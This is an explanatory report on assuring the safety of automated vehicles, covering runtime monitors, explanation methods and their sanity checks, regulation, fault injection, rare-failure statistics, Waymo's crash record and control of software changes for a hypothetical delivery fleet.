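Engineers can leave the detector as it is and learn readable rules about when it fails. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, ran a standard object detector on several thousand street photographs and recorded where it missed an object. They also recorded the weather, the type of road, the time of day and measures such as brightness and contrast. Their software then sorted the conditions into groups, each built around a typical example. A photograph with conditions o belongs to the group around example p to the degree

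μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

where σ measures how spread out the group is. The degree is 1 for the example itself and 0.5 at a distance of σ. Rules that use such partial membership are called fuzzy rules.

The software found ten groups and predicted that detection would be reliable in eight and unreliable in two. Those two covered certain dark, clear nights and certain overcast days, both on city streets. The team excluded them from the operational design domain, using the format that ISO 34503 recommends. An assessor can look at the typical photograph for each group and question whether it belongs there. But each exclusion gives single values for brightness, contrast and clearness rather than ranges, so an assessor can't tell from the text how similar a street has to be before the vehicle must stay away. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that one example may represent its group poorly.

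They also built a safety case for encountering a stopped car. They assumed a stopped car every 500 m and put the chance of missing it in any one video frame at no more than 23%. At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, the risk of a miss comes to 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame. An hour contains 36,000 frames, so this amounts to about 18 missed cars an hour, each of which they counted as a crash.

This is deliberately pessimistic, because the car would crash only if it missed the obstacle in 14 frames in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of that would be roughly one in a billion. But misses, like false alarms, tend to come in runs, so the true risk could be almost anywhere between those extremes. The team would need video rather than separate photographs to narrow it down.

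Salvi and colleagues then used the rules as a runtime monitor and compared them with other monitors, including one that raised alarms at random. Their results for hazardous misses, meaning misses that could lead to hitting a stopped car, work out as follows per 10,000 images:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught (safety gain) | Hazardous misses let through (residual hazard) | Needless alarms (availability cost) |
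|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 23 | 4,311 |
| Simple Bayesian classifier | 22 | 35 | 3,906 |
| Decision tree | 11 | 38 | 3,956 |
| Neural network | 48 | 9 | 7,686 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 50 | 320 |

According to the paper's abstract, the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the others, but it caught no hazardous misses. Its advantage was that it rarely interrupted the car. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been just as safe and interrupted the car even less.

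The team argues that little was left to gain, since the rules had already excluded the worst conditions. But within the remaining conditions the detector still missed an object in about 41% of images, and the fuzzy monitor flagged only about 4% of those. The comparison is also flawed, because misses caught and misses let through should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 38 to 57. The monitors were probably not all judging the same images. The test had about 2,300 images, so the fuzzy monitor's rate of 50 hazardous misses per 10,000 images represents only about 11 misses.

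The delivery company could still use such rules before release to choose which conditions to test more thoroughly, but it shouldn't count them as protection on the road.

### Explanations computed after the fact

Another family of methods computes which parts of an image influenced a finished model's answer. The result is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. The simplest version uses the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score S for a label changes when pixel x changes slightly. If the map for a detected pedestrian highlighted the kerb instead of the person, an assessor would have reason to worry.

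Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Plain gradient maps did change, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-filtering layer. But maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed even after the team had randomised the whole network.

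In a second experiment, the team trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation's maps still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produces very similar maps. People find the maps convincing because they show the object's outline.

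Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, which helps to explain the effect. Take four pixels with values of 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the trained network's gradients are 0.5, −0.2, 0.9 and −0.4, the products are 0, 0, 0.9 and −0.4. Random weights might give gradients of −0.7, 0.3, −0.6 and 0.8, and products of 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.8. A map that ignores the signs highlights the last two pixels both times, because they are the only ones that aren't black. A map that shows the signs would reveal the difference, because the signs of both products have reversed.

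Later work has made individual methods harder to judge. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that Integrated Gradients, one of these multiplying methods, fails the test when researchers ignore the signs but passes when they include them. It argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model's weights, and cites evidence that results change with the model and the task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to object detectors, which are closer to what a vehicle uses, and found that the outcome depended more on the detector than on the explanation method.

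So the company can't rely on published results for another network. It would have to randomise the weights of its own detector and see whether the maps change. This test takes little effort, and a map that doesn't change should never go into a safety case. But passing the test proves very little, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about why the model missed a cyclist.

### Features inside the network

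Some researchers try to identify what a network represents internally. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity x inside the first one as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands:

x ≈ Σ_j z_j d_j

Most of the numbers z_j are zero for any given input. Researchers label each direction d_j by the inputs that activate it. If one direction stood for "person" and another for "snow", an assessor could check before winter whether snow weakens the "person" signal.

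*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method recovers the right directions, using artificial data built from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real networks, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. They found mostly the common features, while safety work has more need of the rare ones, such as a feature that matters only on icy mornings.

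On real language models, the team compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some components stayed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 when researchers used the features to edit the model's behaviour. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model itself and found that the autoencoders' scores were often similar to those for a trained model.

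These results undermine the use of a high interpretability score as evidence, but they don't prove that the features are meaningless. One of the restricted versions let each direction turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, so it could still have learned something. For the delivery fleet, this matters most if a language model helps choose the response to a strange scene and the company wants to cite the model's internal features in the safety case. In that case, an assessor should ask what a randomised version scored.

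### Decision records

A record of what the system did is easier to trust than an explanation of why it did it. Investigators know how the Uber car kept changing its label for the pedestrian in 2018 because the car had stored the labels. For each decision, a delivery vehicle could record its mode, what it detected, the monitors' readings, the brake multiplier, the software version and the action it chose. At 1 kB per record and ten records a second, the whole fleet would produce 72 GB a day, which is easy to store.

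Video is harder to store because, at 1 MB a second, it would add 7.2 TB a day. The company might keep only 30 seconds around each alarm, or 216 GB a day if each vehicle has its usual 36 alarms. But then the assessor would never see the failures that raised no alarm, which are the most dangerous. So the company should also keep clips from random moments. One 30-second clip per vehicle per hour would add 60 GB a day, and people could check all 2,000 clips, or a sample, for anything the monitors missed.

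Records are most useful for comparing the safety case with what actually happens. For example, an assessor can count how often vehicles slip at full speed on roads that the friction estimate had classed as safe. Records can show that a network mistook a bin for a person, but not why, and they can't show what a vehicle would do somewhere it has never been.

### Guards or evidence about the learned part

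Engineers disagree about how much of a safety case should rest on the learned part of a system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, would rest as little on it as possible. They want engineers to pursue the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". Engineers can assure conventional software because they know exactly how it works, but nobody knows exactly how a neural network works. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore treat the network as an untrusted black box and surround it with several layers of external checks, so that no single failure causes an accident.

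The slippery-road argument partly supports them, because each retraining of the camera model requires new evidence for that model, while the proof of the simple braking controller still holds. Regulators sometimes reason this way too. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output.

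The difficulty is that a guard also has to perceive the world. If a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace, its guard can use an ordinary navigation system without machine learning. Radar and some geometry can stop a delivery vehicle for a parked van, but they can't determine whether a school bus has its lights flashing or a police officer is waving the vehicle through. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for perception may itself need AI, and ask for AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable" than the systems they monitor. Demonstrating that would require the kind of evidence about a learned component that their approach was meant to avoid. Their position is persuasive for the drone but only partly so for a vehicle in city traffic.

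Others therefore want the safety case to cover the learned part directly. Rueß and Burton's point that training data take the place of a specification supports this, because an assessor who can't read a specification can at least examine the data. EASA holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it, and wants evidence on how developers selected and labelled the data and whether the data are representative. Researchers at the University of York have worked out how to build such a case for an object detector in a self-driving car. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places the AI within an argument about the whole system, so that evidence about a model counts only for the model's role in that system.

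For the delivery company, this would mean showing how many of its training images contain people on snowy streets, how it checked their labels, and how the detection rate at 20 m falls as snow gets heavier. Such evidence is good for finding weaknesses. If only 40 of a million images show a person in snow, an assessor can object without understanding the network.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy typically provide little credible assurance. The stopped-car example partly supports this, since careful work on the detector still left a bound of 18 crashes an hour. Good data and a careful training process make failures less likely, but they don't establish how much less likely. A guard, where possible, is a much better way to reach a very low rate of harm. If a guard isn't possible, weak evidence about the learned part is better than none, but the company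 should use it to justify only limited operation of the vehicle.

A more sceptical group doubts that explanations add anything to testing. Pedestrians need the vehicle to stop, and a test measures directly whether it does. An explanation may itself be wrong, even when it is convincing. Some saliency maps, for example, looked much the same after the model had lost all its learned weights.

The best reply comes from cases where a system passed its tests for the wrong reason. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), examined a classifier that recognised horses well in a standard benchmark. Their maps of what influenced its decisions highlighted a photographer's tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The benchmark couldn't have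 revealed this, because its test pictures had the same tags.

However, the test with the pasted tag proved the point, and the map only helped to choose that test. The company could use all explanations of its camera model this way, as a guide to what to test. If a map highlights the kerb whenever the detector finds a pedestrian, engineers should film people standing away from kerbs and put the results in the safety case, which doesn't need to include the map.

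### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires automatic logs of events. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output, with instructions that state the system's accuracy, limits and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand those limits, override the system and stop it in a safe state. They must also be made aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, including resilience to faults in the system and its surroundings.

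The Act mainly requires information about behaviour and limits, which the company can get from tests and records. It doesn't require anybody to explain the inside of a neural network. Article 43 also usefully allows a system to change without a new assessment if the provider specified the change in advance and documented it at the first assessment. A brake multiplier that may move between 1 and 2 would qualify, but the changes in a camera model that retrained itself on the road would be hard to specify in advance.

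These requirements don't apply yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in 2025, after consultations showed that countries were late to name the responsible authorities and that the technical standards weren't ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment.

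Even then, the requirements will reach road vehicles and aircraft only indirectly. The Act leaves both to their own safety laws, but the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adds rules on AI under those laws. Work on such rules is most advanced in aviation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation.

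EASA's guidance also separates the needs of assessors from those of operators. The first issue of its concept paper on AI covered explanations for both groups in one chapter. In the second issue, from March 2024, EASA moved explanations for engineers, authorities and accident investigators, which are used during development and after operation, to the chapter on AI assurance. It put explanations for pilots and other users during operation in the chapter on human factors. This division is sensible because the two kinds of explanation need different tests. Both must be faithful to the model, but operators must also be able to use theirs in the seconds available.

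In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue for comment. It adds coverage of software that learns by trial and error and of advanced automation whose human user may be remote or absent. The delivery fleet would belong in the second category if it flew.

EASA also suggests questions for authorities to ask an applicant, including what the system should not be used for, how the applicant will detect drift in the data after release, and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. The delivery company would find the last question uncomfortable, because its five assistants can keep up only on ordinary days.

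The United Nations rules for cars rely more on inspecting the manufacturer's work. Under Regulation 157 on lane-keeping systems, the manufacturer must document its safety concept and show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The approval authority keeps a formal set of documents, but more sensitive analyses can stay with the manufacturer as long as assessors may inspect them. The authority also runs its own tests to check that the car behaves as the documents describe.

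The regulation requires each car to record events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and severe failures. These records show who was in control and when. They don't include what the car perceived, so an assessor trying to learn why it braked on an empty road would need the manufacturer's data. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of broader rules for automated driving, which would require a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests and reports from vehicles in use.

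## Testing against unlisted changes and checking again after release

The delivery company's safety case covers the six assumptions in its register. An assessor will also want to know what the vehicles do when something else goes wrong. The company can learn part of this by testing before release, and has to learn the rest from vehicles in use.

### Injecting faults

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something and record how the system responds. They might freeze the front camera's picture while a delivery vehicle drives around a test track. A detector that flags unfamiliar images would probably miss this fault, because the frozen image looks ordinary. A simple check that the picture keeps changing would catch it.

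Engineers should vary the size of each fault to find where the vehicle stops being safe. Suppose they delay the camera's picture by 0.2 s while the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s. The vehicle then first detects a person at 18 m instead of 20 m. The simple braking controller needs 17.5 m, so it can still stop in time. With a delay of 0.3 s, the vehicle detects the person at 17 m and hits them. The limit is 0.25 s, which the company would not have found by testing only a working camera and a dead one.

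For each fault, the engineers should record whether a monitor raised an alarm, which mode the vehicle entered, whether it reached the kerb, and what the assistant thought was happening. If the vehicle parks safely but wrongly reports fog to its assistant, it has failed part of the test.

### Combining familiar conditions

Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent have more than a million combinations, but the company doesn't need to test them all. Most failures involve only a few conditions. The fatal crash with the white truck and the bright sky, for example, required a combination of four factors.

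There are 4,845 ways to choose four conditions out of 20. If each condition has two settings, there are 16 ways to set each group of four, which makes 77,520 cases. A single test of all 20 conditions covers 4,845 of these cases. If engineers set every condition at random, each test has a 1 in 16 chance of including any particular case, and 250 tests have a better than 99% chance of including all of them.

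This method finds unexpected combinations with relatively little testing, but it can miss dangerous ones. "Heavy rain" may be harmless at 8 mm/h and dangerous at 40 mm/h, so some conditions need several levels, which increases the number of tests. A vehicle may also pass a single test of a dangerous combination by luck. And the method only combines conditions that somebody has listed.

### Surprises from a separate team

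The company can't list changes that nobody has foreseen, but it can test the software with surprises its designers don't know about. A separate team invents these surprises and keeps them secret until the software is final. The team should include people who know how vehicles get into trouble, such as an assistant, a mechanic and a firefighter. The team might stretch tape across the road, carry a large mirror over a crossing, or park a lorry with traffic lights painted on its side.

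The vehicle doesn't have to recognise any of these. It passes if it slows down, parks or requests help in time, and if that response does no harm where it happens. Once the designers learn of a surprise, it becomes a listed condition, so the company should add it to the routine tests and have the team invent a replacement. If the designers keep revising the software until it passes the same secret test, they are only fitting it to that test.

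### Generating rare scenarios with AI

Language models can propose test situations faster than a team can. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) tries this on a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles.

The whole process ran on one laptop. One language model wrote layouts from descriptions of the robot, the room and the safety requirements. A different model criticised them, because the first had judged its own work too leniently. The first model then revised the layouts, and a simulator ran each one 50 times. If the robot did badly on a layout, for example by succeeding in 45 runs or fewer, the software requested similar layouts. Otherwise it requested one unlike the recent ones.

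The team generated 512 layouts this way and compared them with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot, which had trained on 15 million random scenarios, succeeded in 82% of runs in the first random set and about 80% in the second, which had more obstacles. On the AI's layouts, it succeeded less often and hit more obstacles. In the lowest-scoring layout, a dense cluster of obstacles near the start led to 89 collisions in 50 runs, and the robot ran out of time in 15 of those runs. The tests also showed that the robot can't detect when it is boxed in. It either keeps trying until time runs out or pushes an obstacle out of the way.

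The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. The AI usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most allowed, and some of its layouts exceeded the obstacle limit. Crowded rooms are harder, so random layouts with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer baseline. The AI also covered less of the room, mostly placing obstacles along the eight main compass directions. Hodge and colleagues sensibly recommend using both methods, with random layouts for coverage and the AI's for difficult cases.

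The format is a bigger limit on testing for unlisted changes, because the AI could specify only tiles and stationary obstacles. It could arrange these in new ways but not invent a new kind of object. The delivery company could instead ask a language model for ideas in plain words and have people build the best ones on a track.

### What passing shows about other surprises

Suppose the separate team tries 60 surprises and the vehicles detect 57 of them, or 95%. With so few tests, the true rate could be from about 86% to 99%. A fleet that meets 72 real changes a day would miss between about one and ten a day.

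Even this range applies only to surprises like the team's. Polling works because the pollster draws people at random from the population, but nobody can draw at random from all the surprises a street will produce. A pass is therefore only modest evidence that the vehicle would cope with something different, although a failure still proves that it has a weakness. A pass is better evidence if the vehicle's reason for passing would apply to other surprises. For example, a vehicle that slowed down because its camera and radar disagreed would probably slow down for other strange objects too, while one that stopped because the tape happened to resemble a barrier might not stop for them.

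The company can estimate how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind of failure. If 200 tests reveal 12 kinds, and eight of these occur only once, the chance is roughly 8/200, or 4%. (This is the Good–Turing estimate, which biologists also use to estimate how many species they have yet to see.) The company has good reason to delay the release if the figure is high, but the figure may be low only because the team has run out of ideas for tests.

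### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a fallback fails with probability p each time a vehicle uses it. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To show that the fallback fails less than once in 1,000 activations, the company needs about 3,000 activations without a failure. If one fails, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes about 4.7/n, where n is the number of activations, so the company needs about 4,700 in total with no other failure. At 10 minutes each, 3,000 activations would take 500 hours on a test track.

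With about 7,200 false alarms a day, the fleet's vehicles would enter slow mode 3,000 times in just over four hours. But nearly all of those activations would happen when nothing was wrong, so they would provide little evidence about slowing down on ice or with a failed sensor. The company needs 3,000 activations in the conditions its claim covers. At 68 true alarms a day, that would take about 44 days on the road, and longer for any particular kind of change.

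Similar trials also provide less evidence. If the company tests in groups of 10 on the same street in the same weather, and all 10 in a group always have the same result, then 3,000 activations amount to only 300 independent ones, and the upper limit is 1 in 100.

### The weakest part of the chain

A change can do harm because the monitor misses it or because the monitor detects it and the fallback fails. If d is the detection rate and q is the fallback's failure rate, the number of unhandled changes a day is

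72 × ((1 − d) + dq)

With d = 0.95 and q = 0.001, this is 3.6 + 0.07, or about 3.7. Making the fallback perfect would reduce the total by only 0.07. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 95.1% would achieve the same, so the company should generally spend its next month on detection, preferably by adding another kind of sensor.

The conclusion is different if most missed changes are harmless. Suppose every failed fallback is dangerous but only one missed change in 100 is. The company would then have 0.036 dangerous misses a day and 0.068 dangerous fallback failures, and the fallback would deserve more attention. The two rates are equal when about 1.9% of missed changes are dangerous. The company shouldn't assume that the changes it misses are mostly harmless, since black ice, for example, is both hard to detect and dangerous.

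The operator can estimate how often the monitor misses real changes from the random video clips it already keeps. One 30-second clip per vehicle per hour covers 1/120 of all driving, so a year of clips would include about 219 real changes, of which the monitor would have missed about 11. That would put the miss rate between roughly 3% and 9%. Watching the clips takes about 17 hours a day, or two people's work. The reviewers would also need records from other sensors, because a person watching video can't see black ice either.

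### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence that a fleet can be safe in ordinary use comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 840 crashes avoided over the same distance. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

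The company counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must send to NHTSA. It takes the human crash rate from police reports in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police.

Even without this last step, Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate, which would be about 2.6 per million miles. Crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent, and the company makes no such correction for them.

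An independent study by IIHS, an American road safety institute, reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read each crash report and judged whether an ordinary driver would have told the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. Their crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

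Together the two comparisons are convincing evidence that the cars have injured fewer people on ordinary streets than human drivers would have. They don't cover snow or freeways, where Waymo had trouble with closed lanes. The cars haven't yet driven enough miles for a separate result on deaths. The figures also combine many versions of the software, so a recent version could be worse than the average. Waymo relies on its safety case, not these comparisons, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

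### Why a good average can hide a fleet-wide failure

Crash rates leave out harm such as the delayed ambulance during the San Francisco power cut. If two other cars collide while avoiding a stalled Waymo, the comparison leaves that out too, because it counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car. (The human figures follow the same rule, so the comparison is fair, but human drivers rarely stall by the hundred.)

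A few years of injury records can also miss rare events that cause a large share of injuries over the long run. Suppose the delivery fleet, which drives 730,000 hours a year, injures one person per 100,000 hours in ordinary accidents, or about seven a year. Suppose also that about once in ten years, a faulty map update or sudden ice injures 30 people in an hour. That adds an average of three injuries a year, nearly 30% of the total. But there is a 74% chance that no such event happens in the first three years, and the record would then show only the seven or so ordinary injuries a year.

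More driving in the same town doesn't solve this. Every hour of driving is a new trial for ordinary accidents, but an ice storm affects all the vehicles on the same streets at once, so it counts as one trial whether there are 200 vehicles or 2,000. By the 3/n rule, three years without a fleet-wide accident show only that such accidents happen less than about once a year. For these events, the company has to rely on tests and calculations, such as simulating a radio failure in all 200 vehicles or having 100 of them send real requests to the five assistants at once.

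### Watching the assumptions

After release, the company should track at least one figure for each assumption in its register and decide in advance when to act on it.

| Assumption | Figure to track | Act when |
|---|---|---|
| Road grip | Slips on roads that passed the grip check | Two vehicles slip on one street within an hour |
| Clean sensors | Vehicles whose drift monitor raises an alarm | Five do so in one day |
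| Working traffic signals | Junctions reported dark | Three are dark in one district |
| Radio link | Vehicles parked because of missing messages | Three park in one district within 10 minutes |
| Accurate map | Age of the oldest uncorrected mismatch | It reaches one day |
| Free assistants | Requests per hour across the fleet | They reach 200 |

The limits should reflect how often each figure rises by chance. At the drift monitor's higher setting, the fleet has about one false alarm a day from clean lenses. If these false alarms are independent, five or more will occur on the same day only about once in nine months, so five alarms in a day justify checking the cameras immediately.

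Near misses give earlier warning than injuries. Suppose the fleet injures somebody about once in 100 days, and the override stops a vehicle with less than 1 m to spare 50 times as often. The company would then expect 15 such stops every 30 days, and most months would pass without an injury. If it set an alarm at 24 stops a month, chance alone would trigger the alarm about one month in 50. If the rate of near misses doubled, the company would notice within a month nearly nine times in ten, whereas it could take years to detect a doubling of injuries.

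People should review each case as well as count them, because a near miss with a parked van may have little to do with the risk on ice. The count can also mislead after a software change. If a new version brakes earlier and more gently, the number of close stops may fall even though the vehicles fail to detect pedestrians as often as before.

IIHS concludes that the current US reporting system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so the public can't calculate crash rates for the other companies.

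### Trying out new software

New software can run in the vehicles before it controls them, in what is called shadow mode. It receives the same camera and radar data as the current version, but the vehicle records its commands without following them. Trapp (2025), in *Resilience Revisited*, proposes using shadow mode to collect evidence that the safety case for a future release still lacks. For example, if the company needed to know how well a new camera model detects people in snow, vehicles could record the model's output throughout the winter.

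Shadow mode tests perception well, because a pedestrian is there whichever version is driving. It is less reliable for testing driving decisions. If the new version had been driving and had slowed down 50 m earlier, the vehicle would have met the next cyclist in a different place, and the recording can't show what would have happened then.

The company can next install the software on 20 vehicles. This limits the harm from a bad update but won't reveal rare problems quickly. To have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in 2,000 hours, the company needs about 6,000 hours of driving, which takes 20 vehicles 30 days. The full fleet would drive that long in three days, but ten times as many vehicles would be at risk.

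Some problems don't appear until every vehicle has the update. Suppose the new version requests help four times an hour instead of once every two hours. With 20 updated vehicles, the fleet makes 170 requests an hour, which is below the alert level of 200 and few enough for five assistants to handle. With all 200 updated, 125 vehicles would be standing still at any moment. The company should therefore multiply the hourly requests per updated vehicle by 200 before it approves the next stage.

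It also needs a way to undo a release, so each vehicle should keep the previous software version and switch to it only when parked. Engineers have to test this switch like any other fallback, because the old software may not be able to read a new map. Switching back doesn't help if the old version has the same fault or if the roads have changed. In either case, the company has to restrict where the vehicles drive, as Waymo did when it took its vehicles off freeways.

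### Approving planned changes in advance

A manufacturer asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a medical device can also submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes later updates. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again.

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) sets out the three parts of a plan. The first lists the specific changes and whether people or software will make them. The second describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model and test it, and what results the model must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

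The FDA gives the example of a system that highlights possible cancers in images made with the help of a drug. The system's plan allows faster software as long as accuracy stays above set levels. A retrained version that processes images 20% faster and is statistically as accurate needs no new application, but a version for use with a different dose of the drug needs one because the plan didn't include that change.

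The plan can't change what the device is for. Changes must also be specific enough to test, which rules out a general permission to improve. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) transcribes the December 2024 version of the guidance, under which retraining that misses its targets counts as a departure from the plan. A significant change that departs from the plan will probably need a new application, and so will most changes to the plan itself. The current version, from August 2025, also sets out when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

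The guidance covers devices that update themselves automatically, but the FDA had not authorised any as of November 2024, according to Healthcare Dive. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most makers of AI devices don't have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the researchers called a "missed opportunity".

A similar plan would suit the delivery company's camera model. It could permit retraining on new images from the same streets and cameras, as long as detection at 20 m stayed above a set rate in each kind of weather. After the first flood, the company could then quickly teach the model to recognise deep water, but the plan would not let the company use the new model to start driving through water. Advance approval can speed up the response to an unforeseen change only if somebody planned that response.

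### When to reopen the assessment

California already requires new approval for some changes to robotaxis. A manufacturer must amend its application to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it expands the area where its cars drive. The California Public Utilities Commission requires a revised passenger safety plan for changes that would "materially affect the approaches" in the old one. Waymo's newest areas and its new vehicle, the Ojai, passed the DMV's review in November 2025. The commission's review took from January to August 2026.

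A process that takes months is reasonable for a new city but not for every software update. The delivery company and its assessor could agree on the following rules.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The brake multiplier moves between 1 and 2 | Record it |
| A retrained camera model passes the tests in the approved plan | Release it in stages |
| The fleet enters a new town, gets a new vehicle or accepts heavier rain | Reopen the assessment first |
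| The fleet grows to 300 vehicles with the same five assistants | Reopen the staffing calculation first |
| Engineers change the override, a monitor or the plan itself | Reopen the assessment first |
| A tracked figure stays past its limit | Restrict the vehicles, then reopen the claims that rely on it |
| Something happens that nobody had listed | Restrict the vehicles, add it to the register and reopen the claims it affects |

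Fleet growth is easy to overlook because no individual vehicle changes. Five assistants can keep up with 200 vehicles as long as each vehicle makes no more than 1.5 requests an hour. With 300 vehicles, the limit falls to one request an hour, so a smaller disturbance would be enough to jam the fleet.

Small losses in detection can also add up. If each of ten updates is allowed to lower the detection rate by 0.5 percentage points, the rate can fall from 95% to 90%, doubling the number of missed changes from 3.6 to 7.2 a day. The company should compare every update with the version the assessor originally approved.

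Changes outside the company can also make a new check necessary. If the phone network switches off an older type of mast, the radio link may get worse even though nobody has changed the vehicles. The company should then recheck the claims that depend on the link, such as those about remote help. It doesn't need to recheck the proof of the braking controller, because the controller works without a radio.
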